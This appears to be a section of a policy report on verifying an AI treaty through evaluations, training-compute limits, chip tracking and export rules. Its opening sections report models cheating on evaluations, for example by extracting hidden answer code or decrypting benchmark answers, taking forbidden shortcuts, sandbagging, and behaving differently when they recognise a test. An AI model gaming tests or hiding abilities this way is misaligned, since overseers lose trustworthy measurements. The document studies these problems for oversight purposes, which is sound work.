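Even a high score proves ability only if the model did the task. When the research organisation METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based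 on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which differ only in how it counted cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

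The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. If a treaty set its limit at 40 hours, an ordinary working week, the model would be legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under either of the others. Both published intervals contain or touch that limit.

At a large reprocessing plant, the IAEA also gets an uncertain figure, but it knows roughly how uncertain the figure is and could improve it with better instruments. Better instruments would not settle how to count cheating when testing a model. Counting it as failure makes sense if the goal is to measure how much honest programming a model can do. For a treaty about loss of control, though, a model that breaks into the grading system may have shown the ability that matters most. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be not significantly beyond the best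 existing models, but it based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, because its own test was inconclusive.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. An inspectorate could not accept such terms. The OPCW, for example, chooses which laboratories analyse its samples, and the state under investigation has no veto over what they report.

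### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a uranium sample, some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and models that appear safer under test than they are. The problem extends beyond one company or country. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when someone is evaluating them.

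Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. The BrowseComp benchmark tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web, and its answers sometimes leak onto public pages. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A treaty body could keep its questions secret to prevent this. But a government accused on the basis of secret questions would want to see them, and its companies could then train their models on them.

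The best evidence on how much this distorts results comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six models heeded warnings they met while working, both in a safety test and in comparable real use. Every model did worse in the test, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. The gap was 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

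Telling a model only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but its guess about what the evaluators wanted did. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they inferred the aim correctly. They succeeded in only 22.8 per cent when they thought they were being tested on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the genuine warnings as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models either the right aim or the wrong one, the results moved substantially in opposite directions, so the link is probably causal. However, the test cases only approximately matched real cases.

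A smaller experiment found a change in the more familiar direction. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two of Anthropic's models in an environment built to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

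Both experiments concern conduct, but a treaty limit on capability would need tests of ability. The case for worrying about deliberate underperformance on ability tests is weaker so far, but a treaty has to allow for a developer who wants the model to do badly. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only then. A developer could do something similar with an AI model. In 2024 researchers trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Further training often brought the skill back, so inspectors could use it to look for hidden skills if they had the weights and enough time.

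American researchers had caught Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The equivalent for a model is to observe it in ordinary use, as OpenAI did with its own records, but those records belong to the developer and exist only after release. According to Infobae, OpenAI also finds that each generation of models is better at recognizing artificial tests, so the next generation may recognize a test that the last one did not. OpenAI still uses fixed sets of tests to compare models and to detect when one gets worse. Evaluations are useful when, as in that work, the tester controls the model and wants accurate results, but they are a poor basis for a legal limit that the model's owner wants to stay under.

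### Training compute as a stand-in

If nobody can reliably measure the danger in a model, a treaty can instead measure something that went into making it, usually total training FLOP. Computing power is easier to measure and restrict than a model, and it is a reasonable guide to ability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that adding more of it reduces a model's prediction errors at a fairly predictable rate. The European Union's AI Act already has a limit of this kind, and the draft by Scher and colleagues has two. The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 in the table are outside estimates.

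| Training FLOP | Example | EU AI Act | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | GPT-2, about 10²¹ | No presumption | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ | No presumption | Inspectors must approve the run first |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10²⁴ | No presumption | Banned |
| Above 10²⁵ | GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities | Banned |

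The EU AI Act treats training compute as evidence of a model's capability and allows for that evidence to be wrong. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. But the developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

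Scher and colleagues' definition cannot be tested, so they rely on their limits instead. Under Article II, any AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation from the treaty's technical body "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The body can grant exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. Without one, a laboratory that used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a weather model would count as seeking superintelligence, whatever its staff intended.

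This presumption resembles the general-purpose criterion, which treats an implausible quantity as a sign of a forbidden purpose. A chemical company can show its ink orders to explain the quantity, but Article II makes no provision for a rebuttal. That is harsh, but probably deliberate. The drafters want to stop accidents as well as plots, so an innocent explanation would not reassure them, and a laboratory with a good reason could have asked for approval first. The wording needs more work, because it isn't clear whether "limits" includes the duty to get approval above 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. If it does, a university group that forgot to apply would fall under the same presumption as a government running a secret programme.

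FLOP also needs a definition, since chips can work with numbers of different lengths. Scher and colleagues count either the number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations in 32-bit format counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and is illegal. Developers also can't get under the limit by using very short numbers, because every operation counts as at least one.

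It is harder to say which computing to count toward a model's total. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. The recitals of the EU Act include the computing used to generate that text. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts processes that adjust a model's weights, which on a plain reading leaves out the computing used to write the text. A developer could therefore move much of the work outside the draft's count, though inspectors who review the training data before approving a run might notice.

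Inspectors also can't work out from a model's file how many FLOP were used to train it, because that total is a fact about the model's history. They can measure uranium's enrichment without knowing how a plant enriched it. A limit on training FLOP is therefore only as good as the monitoring of the chips during training.

### How good a stand-in it is

Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, made the main case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold would probably fail to reduce the risk. At the time, each new generation of leading models still generally used more compute than the last, so her critics could regard this as a future problem.

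Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, the weaker model it released six months earlier. OpenAI has not published the totals. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attributes the gain to more post-training on a smaller base model, and concludes that the scale of pre-training no longer determines which models are the most capable. One pair of models from one company is too little evidence for that conclusion.

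A threshold also doesn't have to rank models correctly to catch them. Both models were very probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's limit would have covered both. A wrong ranking matters when the limit falls between two models and lets the more capable one through. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests how this could happen on a larger scale. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts at each question or reasons at length before answering. These figures are illustrative, but 10²⁴ is the level at which Scher and colleagues start their ban. Existing laws that use training thresholds attach no duties to the computing a model uses after training.

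Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the best-known defence of compute thresholds, also in 2024. They argued that training compute is the most suitable first filter because it broadly tracks capability and regulators can measure it early and check it from outside. They would use it to decide which models deserve a closer look, but opposed using it alone to decide what a developer must do. *Beyond Training* similarly calls thresholds a useful pre-screen.

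That defence supports the EU's rule much better than a ban. If the EU's filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to fill in some forms, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues would stop it from being trained. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. None was a superintelligence, so as a test for superintelligence the limit had produced only false positives.

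Supporters of a limit on training compute would rather limit capability directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Developers can forecast a model's average prediction error, but they can't tell from it when a particular skill will appear. The limit is meant as a safety margin, so it also covers some models that would have been harmless, much as a speed limit applies to drivers who would not have crashed. The technical body can lower it as algorithms improve. Governments also have less to argue about when a limit is a number rather than a description, as with the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974.

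The draft still uses capability tests below the limit. Inspectors can evaluate models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP and stop a run that shows worrying abilities. Using tests in this range is sensible because a mistaken result does less harm when the model is small. Above the limit, the draft bans many harmless models to avoid one fatal one. More accurate tests would allow it to ban fewer harmless models, but the tests of 2026 are far from accurate enough.

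## AI chips as the item that can be counted

If an AI treaty limits training FLOP, inspectors would have to count chips the way nuclear inspectors count fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium). Baker proposed this in 2023. A year later, Sastry and colleagues made what became the usual case for it, based on four features of AI computing: outsiders can detect large amounts of it, sellers can withhold it, anyone can measure it, and very few firms make the chips. Hatz finds the same reasoning in several later strategies, including O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace", in which member states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and keep chips from countries that stay out.

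A chip is in one place at a time and can't be copied like a file. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and a thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. A purchase of that size is beyond hobbyists and leaves invoices, shipping papers and people who remember installing the racks. Inspectors who knew where all the chips were would know everywhere that somebody could be training a dangerous model, much as inspectors who know where all the plutonium is know where somebody could be making a bomb from it. Counting chips works only if inspectors can account for nearly all of them and the ones they miss are too few to train a dangerous model.

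### A short supply chain

The first of these looks most achievable at the factory. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and think that only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory mounted beside the processor, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the memory to the processor.

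Inspectors at these few sites could record every chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that this would work today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. A factory for leading AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret, whereas Iran built much of its uranium plant at Natanz before anyone outside revealed it.

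If a treaty tracked new chips, inspectors would also need to search for old ones only once, when the treaty starts. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose most of its value within a decade. Plutonium-239, the main bomb isotope, lasts far longer, with a half-life of 24,000 years.

A treaty would have to cover Taiwan, where TSMC is based, although most governments don't recognise it as a state. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT either, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

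China is the larger gap because it is building its own supply chain. Huawei sells the CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips that is roughly as fast as 300 H100s. China's main chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and uses older ones, which makes good chips slower and more expensive to produce. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The estimate is old, and Kessler had a reason to present the controls as working. Even so, at the speed of the chips in the CloudMatrix, 200,000 chips would equal about 156,000 H100s, enough for 156 clusters of a thousand. That is a small share of the world market, but a large number of clusters for a treaty meant to cover each one.

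If China stays out of the agreement, its chip factories would weaken any embargo, an objection to chip controls raised in an AI Frontiers commentary. If it joins, as Scher and colleagues intend, inspectors would monitor Chinese factories as they would factories elsewhere, and the draft agreement would require any plant they could not monitor to stop production.

### The covered chip cluster

The central unit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is the covered chip cluster, which means any set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents. Governments must declare such clusters and let inspectors monitor them. The draft counts chips as one set if any of these conditions holds:

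- They are physically in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- Somebody has networked them to work on the same job.

The drafters measure speed in total processing performance (TPP), a figure that US export rules also use. It is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. For an H100 that gives:

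990 × 16 bits = 15,840 TPP

15,840 × 16 chips = 253,440 TPP

H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two such servers in one building are exactly at the limit of 16 H100s and can stay undeclared, but adding a third makes them a covered chip cluster. Every supercomputer is over the limit, and so is a single server with eight B200s, because each B200, the H100's successor, is about 2.3 times as fast.

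The line has to fit the draft's limits on training, so Scher and colleagues worked out how quickly 16 H100s could reach them. They assumed 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 50 per cent utilisation, because real chips spend much of their time waiting for data:

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

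10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

So a person with an undeclared set of chips just under the line could reach, in about a week, the level where inspectors must approve a run. Reaching the level that the draft bans would take two years, which the drafters call "somewhat impractical". The table does the same calculation for other sets of chips. The middle column is for the draft's limit on further training of models that existed before the agreement.

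| Chips | Approval needed (10²² FLOP) | Limit on post-training of older models (10²³) | Limit on training (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, a stricter line the drafters consider | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 16 H100s, the draft's line | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 758 H100s, the trigger in the US rule of November 2026 | 4 hours | 37 hours | 15 days |

The middle column shows a weak point in the draft. Somebody could download an open-weight model and pass the post-training limit on 16 undeclared H100s in 73 days, a practical length of time. The run would use about a third of the computing that trained GPT-3, all of it to improve a finished model. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 TB of memory between them, which is too little for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB file but enough for many smaller open models.

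Scher and colleagues had two other reasons for choosing 16. Few private individuals own half a million dollars' worth of chips, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. Small clusters are also hard to find, so a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. The treaty's technical body could still reduce the limit to 8 if necessary.

The 16-H100 threshold was set for these practical reasons, whereas the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg of plutonium is an estimate of what a bomb takes. Nobody claims that 16 H100s are the fewest that could produce a superintelligence. The threshold is a compromise between what inspectors might find and what ordinary people might own, and it depends on the training limits, which are cautious guesses.

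### How chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium is always radioactive, even in storage, so radiation detectors at a border can pick it out in a lorry. An unplugged chip in a crate gives off nothing, and 16 H100s would fit in a van and look like any other computer equipment.

Training doesn't use up chips, which makes counting simpler. Inspectors don't have to account for nuclear losses, and the number of chips should match the register exactly, as fuel assemblies do at a power reactor. But it also means that a count won't reveal misuse. A state that diverts plutonium from a civilian store to a bomb leaves the store short, whereas a company can use declared chips for a banned training run without changing the count. A chip count can therefore show that nobody has moved the chips, but inspectors need the chip-use methods described earlier to find out what the chips were used for.

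Chips also have far more legitimate owners than nuclear facilities do. The IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities, most of them run by governments or large utilities that expect inspectors. AI chips belong to cloud companies, universities, hospitals, banks and start-ups. Scher and colleagues would let these owners keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger monitored building and use them remotely. Many companies already use chips remotely by renting computing from a cloud provider. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would be harder to persuade, and their draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. That makes the treaty easier to sign, but a government would be most likely to hide something at those sites.

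Uranium has a fairly clear boundary, but Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The best AI chips are easy to recognise today by their large high-bandwidth memory, but a gaming card does the same kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, has a TPP of roughly 5,300, a third of an H100's. About 48 of them match the total TPP of 16 H100s and cost $77,000 instead of half a million.

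The drafters are right that nobody would cross the threshold by accident with a few old games consoles, but an esports arena with fifty good gaming computers might. The draft counts chips that are in the same place and could be set up for AI work, so on a plain reading the arena's operator would have to declare them. The arena would be a bad place to train a large model, because each card has only 24 gigabytes of memory and a slow connection to the others. But the duty to monitor sales applies only above one H100-equivalent, so someone who bought gaming cards two at a time would not attract notice. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, which is reasonable as long as a dangerous model takes far more computing power than a room full of gaming cards can supply.

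### Twenty million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of them to individual companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller known firms or to owners it could not identify.

It is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI traced only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, using public sources, mostly permits, company documents and satellite images. It was looking only for very large sites, and governments with access to sales records and the power to demand declarations would do much better. Most of the missing chips are probably held by small companies that nobody has asked yet.

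But even an accurate count would miss many chips. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the 20.2 million, the accuracy the IAEA expects at a reprocessing plant, 202,000 would be uncounted. If each were as fast as an H100, they would make 202 clusters of 1,000 chips, and each cluster could exceed the draft's training limit in 12 days.

The number of chips also rises every year, whereas the nuclear powers mostly stopped making plutonium for weapons decades ago. Scher and colleagues argue that old, untracked chips still matter despite this growth, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. This seems right, since a thousand hidden chips can do the same work however many others exist. Their draft would let the Executive Council cap yearly production at enough to replace worn-out chips and expand modestly. The clause would be expensive for Nvidia and for the countries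 that now want as many chips as they can get.

The number of smuggled chips is the least certain part of the count. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but they give no source for the figure. An inspectorate could hardly begin its count with an uncertainty of 900,000 chips, though the smuggled chips would be easier to find if China joined the agreement and searched for them.

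Chip tracking also depends on the sellers, because it starts with their records. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy linked to a customer called Megaspeed. Whatever the facts of that case, a regime that relies on a few companies to know their customers has few other safeguards if one of them doesn't.

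### Many small sites

A limit on clusters relies on chips having to be close together to exchange the large amounts of data needed for training. If developers can train a model on small groups of chips in different towns, each group can stay under the limit.

The line is low enough that this would take only a few groups. One set of 16 H100s needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so four sets would need six months if they lost no efficiency by working apart. Four sets cost about $2 million and could fit in four ordinary offices.

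The draft does forbid this. Chips networked for the same job count as one cluster wherever they are, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into training methods that work outside monitored sites. But inspectors would have to find out that four unremarkable offices were working together, and the 25-gigabit condition would not help them much, because training can run over much slower links. Developers trained INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, across continents. At one byte per weight, each of its updates is 10 gigabytes, which would take about three seconds to send over a 25-gigabit link. An ordinary 100-megabit broadband line would take 13 minutes, well within the 38 minutes between updates.

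INTELLECT-1 is another indication of how far the method had got by late 2024. Prime Intellect trained it on up to 14 servers of eight H100s, so each server was half the size of the draft's threshold. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training on about a trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP. That would need approval under the draft but is only about a sixteenth of the banned level.

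Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across many computers, because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, and separate machines can do that without exchanging data with one another. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025. Scattered computers made the attempts, and a central group of chips updated the weights.

Nobody has trained a leading model by spreading out the training. The largest leading models have at least a hundred times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, and 16 H100s cannot hold the weights of a model like Kimi K3, let alone train it. Spreading training out therefore weakens the draft's threshold most for small and medium-sized models, which matter if a model trained with just over 10²⁴ FLOP could be dangerous.

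### Renting chips in another country

People can also use chips remotely. A company in Beijing can rent a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights without any chip crossing a border.

A country that cannot enrich uranium can pay a foreign plant to do it, much as a developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre. The enriched uranium then has to travel home, and inspectors can match the shipment at both ends. Training on rented chips produces a file, and the data centre still has every chip it started with, so a count of the chips would not show that a model had left.

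From October 2023, US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips for their foreign data centres but did not clearly stop them from renting time on chips owned by others, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies made wide use of such rentals. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American clouds. He also said that Malaysia had added about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

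The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, acted against the practice on 16 November 2026 with a rule that took effect three days later, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips, because an executive order has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

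Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a significant amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the trigger as more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s:

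12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

This is 47 times the limit in the draft treaty. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a Chinese company renting just under the bureau's limit could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days and match the computing used for DeepSeek-R1 in two months, without anyone applying for a licence. The bureau wants to stop embargoed countries from training and running the most advanced models, while the drafters want to stop everyone from developing models close to that level.

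The bureau faced the same problem of linked chips as the drafters and solved it in much the same way. The limit covers one data centre or several linked ones, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked sites are those that operate as a single whole by sharing resources, balancing workloads or copying data between them. A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers. If it then ran one training job across all three, the sites would arguably become linked, but the providers might not know.

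The rule also applies to chips after they leave the United States. If a foreign data centre later starts renting more than the limit to a restricted customer, its owner or operator needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. Exporters are supposed to check who owns the data centre's customers, and they can no longer claim not to know if the data centre refuses to tell them. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts. It also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company.

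So the bureau no longer controls only objects. To apply the 12-million limit, somebody has to establish who the customer is, who owns it, and whether it is training a model for someone else. Company records establish this less reliably than scales measure plutonium. There are also some signs of physical accounting. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA, and a treaty body would want both figures.

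Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the same rule deleted the export control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It was the only US export control on weights. The deletion fits the argument for counting chips instead of files, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule and nobody learned whether a control on weights would have worked.

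The new rule may not survive in its current form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. It had also backed a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had any. The bureau now maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

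Remote access would be a smaller problem under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because its limits apply to the job rather than the customer. A company from a country outside the treaty could rent chips in a member country, but inspectors would monitor those chips and stop any banned training run. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on renting to outsiders as a further step if this proved too lenient. Their approach assumes that inspectors can tell what a rented chip is doing. The American rule depends mainly on which company ultimately gets the computing power and how much it gets, although the exemption for recommender systems also depends on what the chips are used for.

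## How better algorithms wear down a limit on computing

A treaty that capped training FLOP and counted every chip would still weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a given level of ability takes. If one model needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and a later one needs half as much, efficiency has doubled. The 16-chip threshold for a covered chip cluster would weaken too, since it works only if 16 H100s are too slow to train anything dangerous.

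Better training data also counts as an efficiency gain, and may account for much of the overall gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an openly opinionated review of the evidence, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model. It kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took only 3 per cent as much computing to train.

### How researchers measure the gains

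In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They found that the computing needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the requirement falls about threefold a year (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8), and the interval gives a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure to justify parts of their draft.

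That figure describes mostly older models and only pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer and more varied tests. They worked roughly like this:

1. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using results from 38 benchmarks.
2. They took three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, every model has the same training recipe and only the size differs, so the family shows how much ability extra computing buys.
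3. For the leading models of each period, they subtracted what computing alone would explain and credited the rest to better algorithms and data.
4. They converted the yearly rise in that remainder into a saving in FLOP.

In symbols, C = k × ln(F) + b, where C is ability, F is training FLOP, k is how much ability more computing buys, and b is the remainder. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year:

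yearly saving = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6-fold

The weak point is k, which is based on twelve models from one company. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold saving, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold saving, a figure the researchers distrust. Their full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

A treaty also has to account for catch-up, meaning how soon people can match an existing ability with less computing. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the rate of catch-up for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several levels on an index of benchmark scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computing than any before them. The training computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

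Epoch AI notes that such lines pass through only a few models and sometimes give absurd rates, in one case 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper on benchmarks, criticised the method in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first attributed the high figures to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew this explanation after a rerun without them gave rates of 16-fold and 44-fold. He still thought the figures too high, partly because newer models are more closely tuned to the benchmarks and often use more computing to answer. But he agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. The post's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

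Epoch AI's reviewer estimates algorithmic progress at about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and adds that his answer might change from day to day. The evidence therefore supports an estimate of several-fold a year, but little more precision.

### What the gains do to a fixed limit

Suppose some ability takes 10²⁴ FLOP of training today. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would need 730 days to do that training. The table shows how long the same 16 chips would need in later years if nobody adjusted the limit, and how far the limit would have to fall to keep covering that ability.

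| Yearly saving | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Limit needed by year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 243 days | 81 days | 27 days | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 122 days | 20 days | 3.4 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 16-fold (MIRI's median) | 46 days | 2.9 days | 4 hours | 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

At a sixfold saving, the limit would have to be below 10²² FLOP by the third year. The draft requires approval only from that level up, so a run that nobody has to report today would then produce the ability the treaty was meant to prevent.

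If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a training run threefold each year, keeping the run at two years would mean lowering the limit from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. Two good gaming cards would then exceed the limit. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), limits on computing probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

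The table assumes that the 16 chips have enough memory for the model, which is not true for the largest ones. It also assumes that the savings arrive steadily, but they can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at a threefold saving per year.

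Another assumption is that whoever owns the 16 chips knows the best methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computing they need for the same ability, while improvements shared across the industry contributed only a 7.5-fold gain over the period studied. An outsider may therefore be years behind a leading company's private methods. But the paper also finds that the computing needed for modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold, so secrecy slows the fall in computing needs but does not stop it.

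The fastest rates in the table may also not apply to abilities that no model has reached yet. Weaker models catch up partly through distillation and by training on text written by stronger models, and a treaty that stopped all large training runs would leave no stronger model to learn from. The 16-fold row is a reasonable guide for abilities that existing models already have, but one of the slower rows is probably a better guide for a first superintelligence.

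### Whether small projects gain as much

All three rows rest on the assumption that a saving measured on large models is equally available to small ones. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to check this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested it by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

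Gundlach and colleagues found that the innovations helped small models surprisingly little. Even after adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain, against the 22,000-fold that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They explain the gap by arguing that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. It needed 7.9 times less computing than the older design it replaced to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the scale of 2023 models, they get a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also finds that some advances help only at large scale and that a few even hurt small models.

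The experiments behind this finding used roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, at least ten million times below the draft's ban, so they are a poor guide to a hidden project, even a small one. Gundlach and colleagues put the 2023 scale at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly where the draft begins to require approval, so their rate of 2.1-fold a year is the one that matters for the treaty. At that rate, 16 H100s would need only 79 days by the third year for work that first took 730, and the limit would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to compensate.

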